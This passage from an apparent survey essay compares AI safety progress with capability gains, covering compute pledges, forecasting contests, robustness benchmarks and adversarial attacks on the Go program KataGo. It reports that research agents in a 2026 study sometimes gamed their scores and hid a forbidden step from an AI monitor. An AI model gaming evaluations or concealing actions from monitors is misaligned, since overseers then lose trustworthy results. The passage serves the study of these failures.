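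The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the last. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Suppose this was 100 units a year, and the company's total then doubled annually to 200, 400 and 800. Safety would get 80 of the 1,500 units used over the four years, or 5.3%, if the promise meant 20 units every year, but only 1.3% if it meant 20 units in total.

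If most of the computing power was due in the last year, even a share of 1% or 2% in the first year would have been compatible with the pledge. That is a generous reading, since the team lasted only ten months and its leaders clearly expected more. But outsiders could not check a similar promise today unless the company also stated the total, the period and which work counts as safety.

### Research by AI agents

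AI agents now do some safety research, so staff numbers are a less useful measure of effort. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of failure in small open models, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, sycophancy and reward hacking.

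For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

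If a model scored 0.6 on a benchmark before training and 0.8 afterwards, it had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The program combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* values and takes the *n*th root. With values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an ordinary average would be 0.33, but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving only some of the benchmarks. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

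For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and in nearly all the open-ended audits.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

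The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck in the scoring. The people earned $150 an hour, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. A full search by five agents cost at most $960, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. The $4 excludes the chips used for training and the work of building the system and checking the benchmarks.

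Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs for cheating and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The monitor that checked the code was based on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

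At these rates, 2,000 hours of work, about a year for one person, would cost $8,000 from an agent and $300,000 from a researcher. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, so counting agents alongside the 620 people would make little sense. The savings apply only where a benchmark can measure success. The agents did not have to decide which failures matter, or judge answers that people cannot check. A higher score on a jailbreak benchmark is weaker evidence than surviving an adaptive attack. This kind of search is harder to set up for interpretability, because there is no known set of correct features.

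Capability researchers can use the same kind of agents, and their work often has clearer scores to optimise. Cheap AI labour could therefore increase the total amount of safety research without increasing its share. Computing power would then limit research more than the number of trained people, and how much of it a company gives to safety would matter more than it did in 2023.

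## The pace of safety results against the pace of capability

Safety's small share of papers and money would matter less if its results kept pace with capability. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a forecasting contest that allows a rough comparison. The group paid professional forecasters, through the platform Hypermind, to predict the best result on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Three measured capability, and the fourth measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

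| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | Classifying altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Only robustness fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that capability was advancing quickly and safety slowly.

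The size of the errors, however, suggests that the forecasters badly underestimated language models but were roughly right about both vision benchmarks, only one of which concerned safety. The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90% probability, while the results for video and robustness fell within them.

The MATH result also depended on a single paper, which Google published on the day the forecasts came due. The paper raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. If the forecasts had come due a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about mathematics as well.

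Small prizes may have limited the forecasters' effort. They came to $5,000 per benchmark over four years, or about $20 per participant for each question. But Steinhardt also paid a well-regarded forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, four years ahead, and even that group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%.

### After the first year

The forecasters had expected the best score on MATH to be 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. It had already reached 69.6% by June 2023, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), passing the 2025 forecast two years early. Robust accuracy reached the 70.4% forecast for June 2022 about a year late. In a copy of the RobustBench ranking on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the lowest score above that level is 70.69%, from a 2023 paper. The record was still only about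 75% in 2025.

The two may have moved at such different speeds because researchers working on MATH and MMLU could start from a general model that someone else had paid for, while robust image classifiers need their own compute-intensive adversarial training. The MATH score rose by about 18 points in the year to June 2023. Steinhardt guessed that about 11 of these came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Google's model, and about 8 from training it on step-by-step solutions, with a small loss from using less mathematical text. On MMLU, GPT-4 set the record of 86.4% without any further training for the test.

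Other forecasters also underestimated capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers predictions that 169 people made in 2022. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts in the relevant subjects had put the chance of this happening by then at 8.6%, and superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, had put it at 2.3%.

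More recent forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters overestimated progress on one programming benchmark and underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. Most of these people worked in AI and expected fast progress, so their success doesn't show that forecasters in general have improved.

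The forecasters were less accurate about danger. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The need for safeguards can therefore grow faster than expected even when benchmark scores do not.

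None of the benchmarks in these later reviews measures robustness, so Steinhardt's comparison rests on one safety benchmark in one year. That benchmark covers only small altered images, not interpretability, reward learning or the safeguards of language models. The comparison gives reason to suspect that safety lags behind capability, but it is too little evidence to measure by how much.

### Why the percentages do not compare

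The contrast looks much starker with a current capability benchmark. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, but the corrections alone could hardly account for a rise of more than 90 points. By comparison, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 8 points over the three years to 2025.

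Even so, mathematical ability did not necessarily improve eleven times as much as robustness, because how fast a score rises depends partly on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a test has 50 problems of nearly equal difficulty. A model slightly too weak for them scores close to 0%, and a slightly stronger one scores close to 100%. If the problems instead ranged from easy to nearly impossible, the same improvement might add only a few points.

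The highest possible score matters too. From June 2022 to 2025, the record for robust accuracy rose from 66.6% to 74.97%. If the ceiling is 100%, researchers removed a quarter of the remaining errors:

(74.97 − 66.6) / (100 − 66.6) ≈ 25%

But some attacked images no longer match their labels, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%. If 90% is the ceiling, the same progress closed 36% of the gap.

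Robustness tests can also become harder, unlike mathematics problems, which stay the same however good the model becomes. A stronger attack can lower the robust accuracy of an existing model.

A better basis for comparison is when each field reaches a level that matters in practice, such as solving problems that researchers care about or withstanding the attacks a product will face. By that standard, capability is clearly ahead of image robustness, since no CIFAR-10 classifier has reached human accuracy under attack.

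### Which safety scores follow capability

The lag might not last if more capable models become safer without separate work. The correlations that Ren and colleagues calculated in *Safetywashing* address this possibility. They compare each model's rank on a safety benchmark with its rank by general capability:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank the same on a safety benchmark as on capability, except that the top two are swapped, the sum of *d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. If the two rankings are opposite, ρ is −1.

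Besides the measures of human preference, scores on tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics closely tracked capability. This is understandable for a truthfulness test built from common misconceptions, because a model needs to know the facts to do well. Scores on fixed collections of misleading inputs also rose with capability. Measures of bias, and of resistance to attacks designed against the particular model, did not closely track capability. On tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models did worse on safety.

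A high correlation does not prove that capability caused the improvement, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. A low correlation may mean only that a benchmark's scores are noisy. The result also comes from the models and training methods of 2024, and a new method could move a model far from this pattern, as CLIP did for distribution shift.

Later evidence on attacks nonetheless agrees with the main finding. The UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attacks on agents. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), by FAR.AI, examined model size in a simpler setting, where every answer is plainly right or wrong. FAR.AI trained language models of different sizes to classify texts, for example as spam or not spam. An attack then added tokens to the end of each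 text to change the answer, either choosing them at random or using gradients to find the most damaging ones.

Larger models gained little robustness from size alone, but they benefited more than smaller models from adversarial training. Developers therefore still need to build defences for more capable models, though those defences may work better.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Language models are not better than people at everything, so their mistakes might disappear as they improve. The board game Go offers a test of this idea, because its best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a leading program that anyone can download. They trained a second program, the adversary, as follows:

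1. Take a copy of KataGo and stop it from learning.
2. Have the adversary play many games against this copy, and use reinforcement learning to make its winning moves more likely.
3. When the adversary plans ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that it will play like the adversary.
4. Start with weak versions of KataGo, and move to stronger ones as the adversary begins to win.

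The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, at a point where the scoring rules used for computer games gave the adversary the win. Go players objected that this exploited a technicality, since people would have scored the position as a win for KataGo.

The team then found an attack that also wins under ordinary rules. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs can easily beat the adversary. Giving KataGo more time to search for moves made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

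Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the attack and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program. He had no help from a computer during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs that it had not been trained against.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They trained a new adversary against each defended program:

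| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Train KataGo on hand-made examples of the ring position | 91% |
| Alternate between training adversaries and training KataGo to beat them, for nine rounds | 81% |
| Replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer | 78% |

The win rates do not reliably rank the defences, because each program faced a different adversary. Some defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood a new one. As with image classifiers, training against one attack gave limited protection against the next.

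These results are stronger evidence than those on CIFAR-10 in one respect. The adversary makes only legal moves and the winner is clear, so nobody can argue that the attack changed the right answer. However, the adversary could train without a time limit against an opponent that was not updated after its losses, whereas a company can limit access to its model and fix a weakness once it appears. Those protections are weaker when a person can learn the attack and use it in a single game, as Pelrine did.

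KataGo shows that a system can be very strong on average and still have serious weaknesses that an opponent can find, though not that every capable system will have them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems could not become robust to attack, but argues that the most serious danger lies in the helper systems that supervise training, such as reward models. If a helper has weaknesses like KataGo's, the system trained with it may exploit them and learn the wrong goal. On this view, a well-intentioned system that outsiders can exploit would be less worrying, especially if it could repair itself.

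### Researchers' ratings

Expert opinion could cover the parts of the three fields that have no common benchmark, but most surveys of AI researchers ask about timelines and risks instead. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research on how important they were and how likely further work was to succeed. Better tests for dangerous capabilities were among the highest-rated areas.

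These ratings help a funder choose projects, but they measure future promise rather than past progress. There were also twice as many areas as respondents, so small differences between areas mean little. The ratings cannot show whether interpretability has advanced faster than robustness, or whether either has kept up with capability.

*AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) gives a more direct but personal assessment. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and worked on the Go attacks, told a meeting of alignment researchers in December 2025 that reasoning models and coding agents had advanced dramatically that year, while harms such as AI-assisted crime and deception had become more visible. This doesn't prove that safety methods got worse, because many more people were using AI systems by then, and a system that acts on its own can do damage that a chatbot with the same flaws could not.
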